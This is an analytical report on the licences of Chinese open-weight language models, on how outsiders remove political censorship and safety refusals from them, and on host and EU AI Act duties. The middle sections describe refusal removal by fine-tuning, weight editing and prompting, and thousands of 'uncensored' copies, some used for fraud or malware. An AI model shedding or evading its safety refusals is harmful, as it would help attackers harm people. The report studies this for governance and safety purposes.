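Alibaba published Qwen-7B in August 2023. It was the first large language model that a major Chinese technology company had opened, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's cloud computing unit debuts two open-source AI language models*. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023) let people use, change and share the model for free, but required a company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users to get Alibaba's permission. It also banned using the model or its output to improve a rival language model.

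These limits protected Alibaba from competitors. The agreement has no list of harmful uses. In a press release carried by Thailand4, Zhou Jingren, then the cloud unit's chief technology officer, said the company wanted to "promote inclusive technologies" and help developers and smaller firms use generative AI.

The *DeepSeek License Agreement* of 23 October 2023 (DeepSeek, 2023) sets no limit on a user's size but bans eleven uses, including any military use, exploiting children, spreading false information to hurt people, and fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. In the preamble, DeepSeek says it added the bans so that it could enforce the licence if people misused the model.

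Anyone who shared or hosted the model had to write the same bans into their own terms. This also applied to derivative models, which DeepSeek defined to include models trained on the original model's outputs.

From late 2024, Tencent's Hunyuan Community License Agreement excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and listed banned uses. Tencent gave no reason for the exclusions in the agreement, though new AI laws in the EU and South Korea are a plausible one. People in the excluded places can still download the files, but they have no permission to use them, which helps Tencent argue that it never offered the model there.

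### The switch to MIT and Apache 2.0

The MIT licence is a few paragraphs long. It lets people do anything with the software as long as they keep the copyright notice, and it disclaims all liability. Apache 2.0 is longer and covers patents, but it is about as permissive.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025 "for clear open access", according to a company statement quoted in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum. For its earlier V2 and V3 models, DeepSeek had put the code under MIT and the weights under a custom licence that banned military use. This split was confusing enough that Legaltech News (2025) reported in April that the custom licence still covered R1's weights, but DeepSeek's own statement is the better authority.

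Alibaba loosened its terms more gradually. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* of 2024 still had the limit of 100 million users, below which it allowed commercial use. Meinhardt and colleagues write that Alibaba restricted the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5 to research, but this seems too strong for the largest version if the 2024 agreement applied to it. They also describe DeepSeek's V3 licence as limiting large-scale commercial use, but the licence contains no such limit.

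Alibaba then released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 in April 2025. It does not appear to have explained the change. Meinhardt and colleagues point to pressure from competitors with highly permissive licences, which fits the timing. Also in April, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*, wrote that the custom licence on Meta's Llama had become a liability now that developers had good alternatives. By July 2025 he reported that Qwen's new models all used Apache 2.0 and Z.ai's used MIT.

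The table lists the main changes. "None found" means that no public explanation from the developer has turned up.

| Date | Model and licence | Limits on who may use it, or how | List of banned uses | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Alibaba Qwen-7B, custom | Permission needed above 100 million monthly users; no improving rival models | No | To help developers and smaller firms |
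| October 2023 | DeepSeek, custom (later used for V2 and V3) | None by size | Yes, 11 items | To be able to act against misuse |
| From late 2024 | Tencent Hunyuan, custom | Excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea | Yes | None found |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, MIT | None | No | "Clear open access" |
| April 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3, Apache 2.0 | None | No | None found |
| July 2025 | Z.ai GLM models, MIT | None | No | None found |
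| July 2025 | Moonshot Kimi K2, modified MIT | Very large products must display the model's name | No | None found |
| Spring 2026 | MiniMax M2.7, custom | Written permission for any commercial use | Unclear | None found |
| July 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3, custom | Agreement needed from hosts with revenue above $20 million a year | No, only a duty to obey the law | None found |
| August 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max, custom | Agreement needed from some businesses with revenue above $50 million a year | Unclear | None found |
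| August 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B, Apache 2.0 | None | No | None found |
| November 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro, custom | Unclear | Unclear | None found |
| November 2026 | Tencent Hy4 | Allows commercial use; territory unclear | Unclear | None found |

### New limits on the largest models

Moonshot AI never adopted a plain MIT licence for its Kimi K2 family. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025) required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2" prominently on its user interface, but did not require payment.

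Kimi K3 came with stricter terms in July 2026. Under the Kimi K3 License, a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, meaning that it sells fairly direct access to language models, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates have made more than $20 million in total over any 12 months.

The revenue doesn't have to come from K3. A cloud company with $500 million in annual revenue that expects to earn $50,000 from K3 still has to sign. A hospital group of the same size doesn't, unless it also sells access to models. Companies that only pass requests on to other hosts are exempt, and so is anyone who uses K3 internally.

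The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. According to The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its 'open' AI model*, Moonshot can ask for up to 30% of revenue. If so, a host that earned $10 million from K3 would owe up to $3 million. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* reports that seven providers on OpenRouter offered the model on the day the weights came out, most at Moonshot's own price. The agreements may be why competition between hosts hadn't lowered K3's price.

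Alibaba followed in August, publishing Qwen3.8-Max and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under different licences. Qwen's release log shows that the two came out within two days of each other. Anyone can sell access to the small model. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that hosts and providers of "AI work assistants" need a separate licence for the large one if their revenue passes $50 million in 12 months. Alibaba sells its own work assistant, QwenWork, so it is charging its direct competitors. The Next Web's sources described the plan as a way to earn money from the heaviest commercial users.

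According to BestHub, MiniMax called the licence for M2.7 "MIT-style" but allowed free use only for purposes such as personal research and local experiments. Anyone selling a product built on the model needed written permission. Among other things, an earlier MiniMax licence required anyone who distributed the licensed model, or a product that used it, to display "Built with MiniMax AI". Anyone who released a new model built from it also had to start the new model's name with "MiniMax".

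Moonshot has given K3.1 Pro its own licence, which Hugging Face lists as "kimi-k3.1-pro". It is unclear how the licence's terms differ from K3's, or whether Tencent's Hy4 keeps the territorial exclusions.

Developers outside China also set such limits. The French company Mistral released Devstral 2 in December 2025 under a "modified MIT" licence that gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, as Willison points out.

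### What disappeared with the banned uses

DeepSeek's list of banned uses barely addressed the dangers that worry safety researchers most. It did not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its ban on breaking the law would cover both, but attacking a hospital's network, for example, is a crime with or without the licence.

The more important of the lost restrictions applied to legal uses. Armies can lawfully use AI, and Cheung and Wang expect the Chinese military, among other institutions, to want weights it can run offline. DeepSeek's old licence prohibited military use of V3, but R1's MIT licence allows it. The old licence also prohibited banks from letting the model refuse loans without human review, even in countries where that is legal, and the MIT licence does not.

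R1's licence also dropped the duty to pass the bans on. The custom licence required anyone who fine-tuned V3 and posted the result to bind the next user to the same bans, while someone who does this with R1 only has to keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek could put bans on future models, but it can't add them to the copies of R1 that people already have.

Moonshot kept one part of the old approach by requiring K3 users to comply with "applicable laws and regulations", a condition that the standard MIT licence doesn't contain.

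### Who could have enforced the bans

If a lender in Frankfurt had used DeepSeek's V3 to refuse loans automatically, it would have breached the licence's list of banned uses. The rejected applicants would have had no contract with DeepSeek, so they would probably have had to rely on German law. DeepSeek could have sued the lender, but its licence would have required it to do so in Hangzhou under Chinese law. If it won, it would still have had to persuade a German court to recognise the judgment. Disputes under Alibaba's 2023 agreement also go to Hangzhou.

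DeepSeek would first have had to find out about any misuse, without usage logs. In the licence it reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it has no way to do so once the weights are on someone else's machine. Alibaba's agreement lets the company terminate the licence, after which the user must delete the model, but Alibaba couldn't check whether the user had deleted it.

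It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since an algorithm, not a person, sets the numbers. If copyright doesn't apply, the bans work only as a contract, and someone who got the file from a friend without agreeing to the licence might not be bound by them.

Hosts were better placed to enforce the list of banned uses. DeepSeek required them to include the bans in their customers' terms, and a host can close a customer's account the same day without going to court.

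No developer of open models appears to have sued anyone for a harmful use that its terms banned. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama, although Meta's terms banned military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but isn't known to have taken legal action.

### Whether the bans were worth keeping

The best argument for a list of banned uses is that honest companies read licences. A defence contractor's lawyers would probably have advised against using V3 because its licence banned military use, even if a lawsuit in Hangzhou was very unlikely. Users can also learn from the list what the developer considers misuse, and hosts can cite it when removing a customer. But hosts can set the same bans in their own terms of service, whatever the model's licence, so they lose little when a developer drops its list.

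The bans also created uncertainty for people who meant no harm. DeepSeek prohibited "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements" without saying whose requirements applied. A German newspaper, for example, could reasonably wonder whether a Hangzhou court would consider articles it published about Chinese politics inappropriate.

Open-source advocates object to use restrictions on principle. In *Please make it truly Open Source or remove the misleading statements*, the Hugging Face user JLouisBiz complained that DeepSeek called its Coder-V2 model open source while banning some uses of it. The Open Source Definition doesn't allow a licence to exclude any field of activity, including military work. The user accepted that naming Chinese courts for disputes breaks no open-source rule, but called it a practical barrier for people elsewhere. A company that combines ten components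 with ten different lists of bans also has to check its product against all of them. This is a good reason to prefer the MIT licence, and DeepSeek's phrase "clear open access" suggests that it mattered to the company.

Dropping the list of prohibited uses probably made little difference to the worst risks. Criminals would have ignored it, and the people it could influence, who were identifiable, had legal advice and had something to lose, were the least likely to attack a hospital. Dropping it did, however, remove a real obstacle to military use.

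The newer commercial terms are easier to enforce because they apply to companies that advertise what they sell. Moonshot can see on OpenRouter which companies offer K3 and check whether they have signed an agreement. It could use the same agreements to require hosts to filter dangerous requests or report attacks, but the reported terms concern money. Databricks, an American data company that sells access to Kimi models, forbids its customers to use them to build competing AI systems. People who download K3 don't face that restriction.

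Even strict agreements with hosts would not cover the users who matter most for safety. A criminal group that runs K3 on chips it rents counts as an internal user under Moonshot's licence, so it needs no agreement and only has to promise to obey the law.

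## How outsiders remove censorship and refusals

DeepSeek's MIT licence lets anyone change R1 and publish the result. In February 2025, a month after R1 came out, the American AI search company Perplexity released a modified version that answers questions about Chinese politics that R1 avoids. Other people have modified open models so that they no longer refuse to help with hacking or fraud, and thousands of these versions are now online.

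### Why a Chinese model may not answer

A user who can't get a proper answer from a Chinese model may have run into political censorship, a safety refusal or a filter. These can look alike, but downloading the weights removes only the filter.

| What blocks the answer | Where it sits | Present in a downloaded copy? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political censorship | The weights | Yes | R1 won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests |
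| Safety refusal | The weights | Yes | A model won't help someone break into a network |
| Service filter | The developer's servers | No | DeepSeek's API returns an error message |

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) separated political censorship from safety refusals by comparing R1 with other models. They collected questions on subjects sensitive in China and removed any that at least one of three American models treated as unsafe. That left about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and the other models did not. R1 refused 2.7% of these and gave stock answers favourable to China to the other 97.3%, so a test that counts only refusals would miss most of R1's censorship.

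The comparison with other models is necessary because many questions about Chinese politics are also dangerous requests. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an older collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects. Someone who trained a model to answer all of them would remove safety refusals as well as censorship, perhaps without noticing.

Filters on a hosted service are easier to spot than censorship trained into a model. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers sent 646 politically sensitive prompts to R1 through DeepSeek's API, which answered some of them only with the error "Content Exists Risk". Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions when they ran the downloaded weights, but Alibaba's web chatbot was much stricter with the same model. Running QwQ-32B at home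 therefore avoids most of the censorship without any changes to the model.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity wanted to use R1 in its own products. According to eWeek, the company said it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". One of its examples was a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, which R1 answered with official Chinese positions. Perplexity named its version R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence, to signal a commitment to freedom of information.

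Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further on new answers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that Perplexity did not disclose where those answers came from. This omission matters because the answers determine whether the new model is neutral or slanted in another direction.

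Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to dodge a question or give an overly sanitised reply. In its model card, *R1 1776*, the company describes the model as fully "uncensored" and reports that it did as well as R1 on maths and reasoning. The card doesn't mention safety refusals, so a reader can't tell whether R1 1776 is more willing than R1 to help with a cyberattack, or whether Perplexity checked.

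Naseh and colleagues tested Perplexity's claim to have removed R1's censorship by putting all 10,030 of their questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API, and it censored none of them. But its answers were not always right. One described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests, which he was not. The researchers also used their own method to make the original R1 answer, then asked two OpenAI models to judge which of the two gave the more accurate replies to 600 questions. One judge preferred R1's reply in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. The judges can make mistakes, and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's work with their own method. Still, training R1 1776 to answer every question may also have taught it to answer when it doesn't know.

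*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters answered questions on every political subject tested, but a compressed copy refused ten groups of subjects, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own API had been serving the compressed version, and Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

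Rounding off the weights can't add information about Chinese politics to a model, so the censorship must have remained in the weights after Perplexity's training. That training had suppressed it, and the small changes from rounding brought it back. Customers who chose R1 1776 because it was uncensored could have been using a censored model without knowing, since Perplexity had tested a different version from the one it sold.

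### How far censorship can be measured and reduced

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, and its answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

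The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. Pan and Xu suspect China's 2023 rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", but caution that their study can't establish the cause. Among the Chinese models, ChatGLM, made by the company now called Z.ai, had the lowest refusal rate. The version they tested was released before the rules took effect, which fits their suspicion, though this is evidence from only one model.

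Test results also depend on the language. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. By contrast, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which tested questions about political figures, found that Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. Perplexity's decision to test in several languages was therefore sensible.

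*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on how far outsiders can reduce the censorship. The researchers wrote 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and listed more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include. Over ten attempts at each question, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters revealed 26% of the facts. After training on general examples of honesty, it revealed 73%. The training examples didn't cover the censored subjects, so the model must already have contained the facts.

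Simpler techniques that do not change the weights also worked on much larger models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba. No technique eliminated the false answers. The researchers chose, from a set of 960 questions, the ones on which Qwen did worst, so an ordinary user would get false answers less often than the study found. They took their facts from an OpenAI model and checked each one with a second model, so they measured agreement with a Western model's account.

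These methods can only bring out what a model learned. For a case study of China's media in a *Nature* paper, researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public dataset used to train language models (Fortune, 2026). Text from a controlled press may shape Western models too. Removing refusals would not correct the resulting slant, because it would be in what the model learned as fact.

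### How common copies without safety refusals are

Safety refusals are no harder to remove than censorship. People can remove either by fine-tuning the model or by editing its weights directly, and both methods cost far less than training a model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse, since CAISI tried to get round the refusals only through prompts. Even with prompts alone, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, though it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. Z.ai had published no safeguard results for the model.

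*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, counts modified models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It reports 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when an automated tool made the job require much less skill. After that, about 338 appeared each month.

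Chinese models were the base for 1% of new modified uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Qwen accounts for 80% of the uploads based on Chinese models. 10a Labs thinks people choose Qwen because it is popular, and nothing in its figures suggests that Chinese safeguards are easier to remove than American ones.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face by early 2025. That is almost the same as 10a Labs' total for originals and compressed copies, though 10a Labs stopped counting a year later. The match may be a coincidence, because the two groups used different methods. 10a Labs searched for keywords and had an AI model classify the results, so it probably missed copies that weren't labeled as such. Lin and colleagues used machine learning to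 find models that resemble known examples, which may include some harmless ones. They report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but the most popular have millions, so a typical copy probably has far fewer than the average. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models as breaking its content policy.

Neither count measures how dangerous the models are. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the uploads have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. A model that size knows much less about hacking than a flagship such as Kimi K3. The copies also don't comply with every unsafe request. According to 10a Labs, a 2025 study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 of these models found that they complied with 74.1% of such requests.

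10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend these models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. No human checked the classifications.

### How much ability the copies keep

Most of the evidence on whether removing censorship weakens a model comes from companies with an interest in the answer. Perplexity reported that R1 1776, its retrained copy of R1, showed no loss in maths or reasoning. Microsoft, which soon afterwards retrained R1 as MAI-DS-R1, found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at maths problems in Chinese, and said its own copy performed on par with R1. Both companies could afford to carefully train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Hobbyists' copies may lose more ability, but 10a Labs, which counted those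 copies, did not test what they can do.

There is good evidence that a well-funded group can remove a behaviour from a large model and keep nearly all of its ability. The evidence is much weaker for the thousands of small copies that make up most of the total.

### Whether removing censorship weakens safety

Casademunt and colleagues observe that Chinese models' political refusals resemble their refusals of harmful requests, so an edit that suppresses refusals in general should remove both. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its safety protections.

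The best evidence that censorship can be removed without making a model less safe is MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's retrained version of R1. According to its model card, Microsoft trained R1 on about 350,000 examples covering topics with reported biases and another 110,000 examples of safe behaviour. MAI-DS-R1 and R1 1776 each answered 99.3% of 3,300 previously blocked prompts in 11 languages. (Microsoft writes that its model "blocked" that share, evidently meaning "answered".) On 320 requests for harmful material, MAI-DS-R1 produced less of it than either R1 or R1 1776.

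Rager and colleagues' results for the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 support the same conclusion. The model still refused requests about weapons, fraud, human trafficking and cybersecurity. It answered on four subjects that DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model refused: drugs, academic dishonesty, workplace problems and environmental destruction. Meta's Llama also answered on all four, so Perplexity's model had moved towards the American norm. But the researchers tested the compressed copy, in which the political refusals had come back. Some safety refusals may have come back too, so the full-precision model could be less cautious than the copy they tested.

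Whether safety refusals survive the removal of censorship depends on the method. Training on particular political subjects can leave them mostly in place, but suppressing all refusals cannot. Microsoft used 110,000 safety examples, which suggests that it did not expect R1's safety behaviour to hold up without them. Perplexity has described no equivalent step. R1 was also less safe to begin with than users of DeepSeek's app might assume. DeepSeek rates the model's own safety as moderate and says it reaches a "superior standard" only with the company's risk control system, which runs on DeepSeek's servers and is therefore missing from downloaded copies.

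### A user's freedom or a failed safeguard

Perplexity sees removing censorship as giving users something they were owed. The American government has some sympathy with this view, since CAISI lists censorship in DeepSeek's models among the possible risks to developers, consumers and national security. A Taiwanese newspaper using a Chinese model to research Taiwan's history would have reason to prefer Perplexity's R1 1776. If the model were closed, the newspaper could only complain to the developer.

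Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, warns in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that terrorists can misuse open models because anyone with enough computing power can adapt and redistribute them, and nobody can recall them. Modified open image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Taking copies down doesn't help much. One account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but other people's copies of the same models remain.

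Both sides are right about the facts, but they are mostly talking about different refusals. Few people outside the Chinese government would defend a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen, while almost everyone would want it to refuse to help a terrorist. The argument for freedom also applies to a few safety refusals, though not to refusals to build fraud tools. Security professionals need help with exploits, and they probably built some of the ambiguous applications 10a Labs found.

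Similar methods can remove trained political and safety refusals, so a developer can't make one kind permanent and leave the other removable. Filtering the training data could separate them. Leaving out weapons knowledge would limit what any modified copy could do, while political knowledge would remain for someone like Perplexity to bring out. A censor could also use filtering to make political information unrecoverable. Casademunt and colleagues recovered information about Falun Gong from Qwen, which shows that Alibaba had not kept every mention of it out of the training data.

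### Whether any pledge covers modified copies

None of the Chinese developers' pledges mentions outsiders who remove censorship or refusals. A developer can satisfy the Alliance's loose clause on open source with refusal training, even if someone else removes the refusals soon afterwards. DeepSeek's old custom licence bound the makers of derivative models, but R1's MIT licence does not.

The Seoul commitments come closest to addressing the removal of refusals. Z.ai and the other signatories agreed to take account of "foreseeable use and misuse". Thousands of modified uploads have made the removal of refusals foreseeable, which gives Z.ai a reason to test its models with refusals removed. DeepSeek's own risk policy partly covers this by testing models without service-level guardrails, but it is unclear whether DeepSeek also removes the refusals trained into the weights, as OpenAI did before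 it published gpt-oss.

A developer can't promise how outsiders will modify its models, and those outsiders have made no safety commitments of their own. The developer could promise that before release it will test a copy with the censorship and refusals removed, and publish what that copy can do. No Chinese developer is known to have made that promise.

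## Who is responsible when Western companies host Chinese models

When an American company such as Amazon hosts a Chinese model, the host can see and refuse customers' requests, while the developer that trained the model can't see how customers use it. European rules place most duties on the developer and few on the host. American politicians mostly blame the companies that buy access, and they also ask little of the host.

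### Three ways to send the same request

Suppose a clerk at a bank in Frankfurt asks the bank's AI assistant, which runs on Kimi K3, to summarise a customer's complaint. The bank's software sends the complaint to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models. Amazon added K3 to Bedrock on 21 September 2026, according to *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026). Amazon's servers run the model on the text and return a summary. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, promises not to share prompts or answers with a model's developer, so Moonshot, which developed K3, never sees the complaint. Cloud companies do pay Moonshot a share of revenue based on how much their customers use its models.

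If the bank used Moonshot's own API instead, the complaint would go to Moonshot, which could refuse it.

The bank could also run a private copy, even on machines it rents from Amazon. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* describes two ways to do this. Amazon would then mainly supply the computers, while the bank would control the software.

| | Moonshot's API | K3 on Bedrock | The bank's own copy |
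|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the weights | Moonshot | Amazon | The bank |
| Who can read the request | Moonshot and the bank | Amazon and the bank | The bank |
| Who can filter or refuse it | Moonshot and the bank | Amazon and the bank | The bank |
| Who can cut the user off | Moonshot | Amazon | Nobody, unless the bank rents its machines |
| Who answers to the customer for a harmful mistake | The bank | The bank | The bank |

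In all three cases, the bank is responsible to its customer because the customer has no contract with anyone else. The cases differ mainly in who can stop deliberate misuse.

Sometimes there is more than one company between a model's developer and its users. Microsoft's customers can use K3 on its Foundry platform through the American host Fireworks AI, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). If one of those customers used K3 in an attack, the police might have to ask both companies for records.

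### What the hosts promise

Amazon started offering DeepSeek's R1 on Bedrock in March 2025, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock*. By December it also offered models from MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025). Its main assurances to customers are about data, such as a promise that data will stay in the EU if the customer picks a European data centre. That would satisfy a bank that did not want to send documents to China, but it doesn't cover how the model behaves.

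Amazon offers Guardrails, a set of filters for harmful content and for prompt attacks (text written to trick a model into ignoring its instructions). IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026), which reads like a company announcement, describes these filters as applying to Kimi automatically. That seems too strong, since Bedrock customers normally set up a guardrail themselves and attach it to their requests. Guardrails can help a bank stop its chatbot from insulting people, but they do little against a customer who is the attacker, because that customer won't switch them on. Against such customers, Amazon has automated abuse detection and an acceptable-use policy that forbids attacks on other people's systems.

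When Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its catalogue in January 2025, it said it had red-teamed the model and reviewed its security, but it published no results with the announcement. It turned on a content filter by default and let customers opt out. In May 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that Microsoft had changed DeepSeek's model itself to remove "harmful side effects", but he did not say what the changes were. A host that retrains a model can fix problems that filters miss, but its customers then have to trust the host as well as the developer.

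Smaller hosts compete largely on price and have less reason to add safeguards. In Agarwal's audit, K3 ran on one such host with no filter. Some hosts offered K3 on the day its weights came out, so they had only hours to test it unless Moonshot gave them early access. Amazon took eight weeks, but the delay is not good evidence of careful testing, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google were still in early talks with Moonshot about sharing revenue in late August, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026).

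The contracts shift responsibility towards the customer. Amazon's standard agreement has long made customers responsible for whatever happens under their accounts, and has required them to cover Amazon's losses if a third party sues over their use. A bank can accept such terms because it has lawyers and insurance, but the terms offer little protection against a criminal who signed up with a false name and a stolen card.

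### The developer's duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". These models include every large language model discussed here. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), by the Chinese legal commentator 张颖, explains that a provider is a company that places a model on the EU market under its own name, and that placing it on the market means supplying it there for the first time.

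Under that definition, Moonshot is almost certainly the provider of K3. It had sold access through its API since July and had publicly released the weights eight weeks before Amazon listed the model. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models places no duties on a company that only hosts one.

Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test their models against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*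 (2025).

A provider that publishes a model under a free and open licence is exempt from writing the technical documentation, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk.

In *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), 张颖 puts the cut-off at 70 billion parameters, but the Act measures training computation. By the usual rule of thumb for training computation, K3.1 Pro would reach the threshold after

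10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 16 trillion. DeepSeek trained its much smaller V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, so K3.1 Pro has very probably passed that point. The EU would then treat it as a model with systemic risk, even though it may be well below the 10^26 calculations in China's proposed export controls.

The licence matters too. In July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said a licence isn't free and open if it limits the number of users or requires some businesses to get a separate commercial licence. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max probably don't qualify, because large hosts need a separate agreement to sell them. Alibaba's small Qwen3.8-27B, which is under Apache 2.0, probably does.

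### When someone else becomes the provider

A company that modifies a model can become the provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model just over the systemic-risk threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations.

This rule exempts a small company that adapts a model to write insurance letters, but it also exempts people who remove safeguards. Retraining K3.1 Pro to undo Moonshot's data filtering might take about 1.9 × 10^20 calculations, less than 1/17,000 of the number that would make someone a provider. The rule is based on how much computation went into a change, and a change that takes little computation can still be dangerous.

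A company can also become the provider without changing the model. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the second company takes on the developer's duties. Tencent's Hunyuan licence excluded the EU, so a Munich software firm that sold a product built on the model there would break the licence and have to summarise training data it had never seen.

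### If the developer appoints no representative

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before supplying a model there, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative keeps the documentation and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

If Moonshot appointed no authorised representative in the EU for K3.1 Pro, it would probably be breaking the law, and the Commission could fine it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with revenue as small as DeepSeek's, the maximum would be €15 million. Collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou or Beijing could be difficult.

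Moonshot's duties would not pass to Amazon, but the Commission would have other ways to press the developer. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). An order to Moonshot could end its API sales in Europe but could not retrieve downloaded copies. It might still get the big cloud providers to stop offering the model, because Amazon would have a lot to lose by selling a model in Europe that the Commission had ordered off the market, even if the order was not addressed to Amazon.

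So the Act has the most force against developers that want European income. The revenue-sharing deals give Moonshot more of that income, which makes it easier to regulate than a developer that publishes under the MIT licence and earns nothing from hosts.

### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, didn't tell Euractiv which companies received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), so it isn't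 public whether any Chinese developer did.

About 190 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. According to 张颖, no leading Chinese model developer had signed by early August, and Lenovo was the only Chinese company on the list. A developer that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance in some other way.

Amendments called the AI Omnibus have since postponed part of the Act. According to the European Commission, the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted before the amendments passed that the delay would not affect enforcement against model providers. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027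 to comply.

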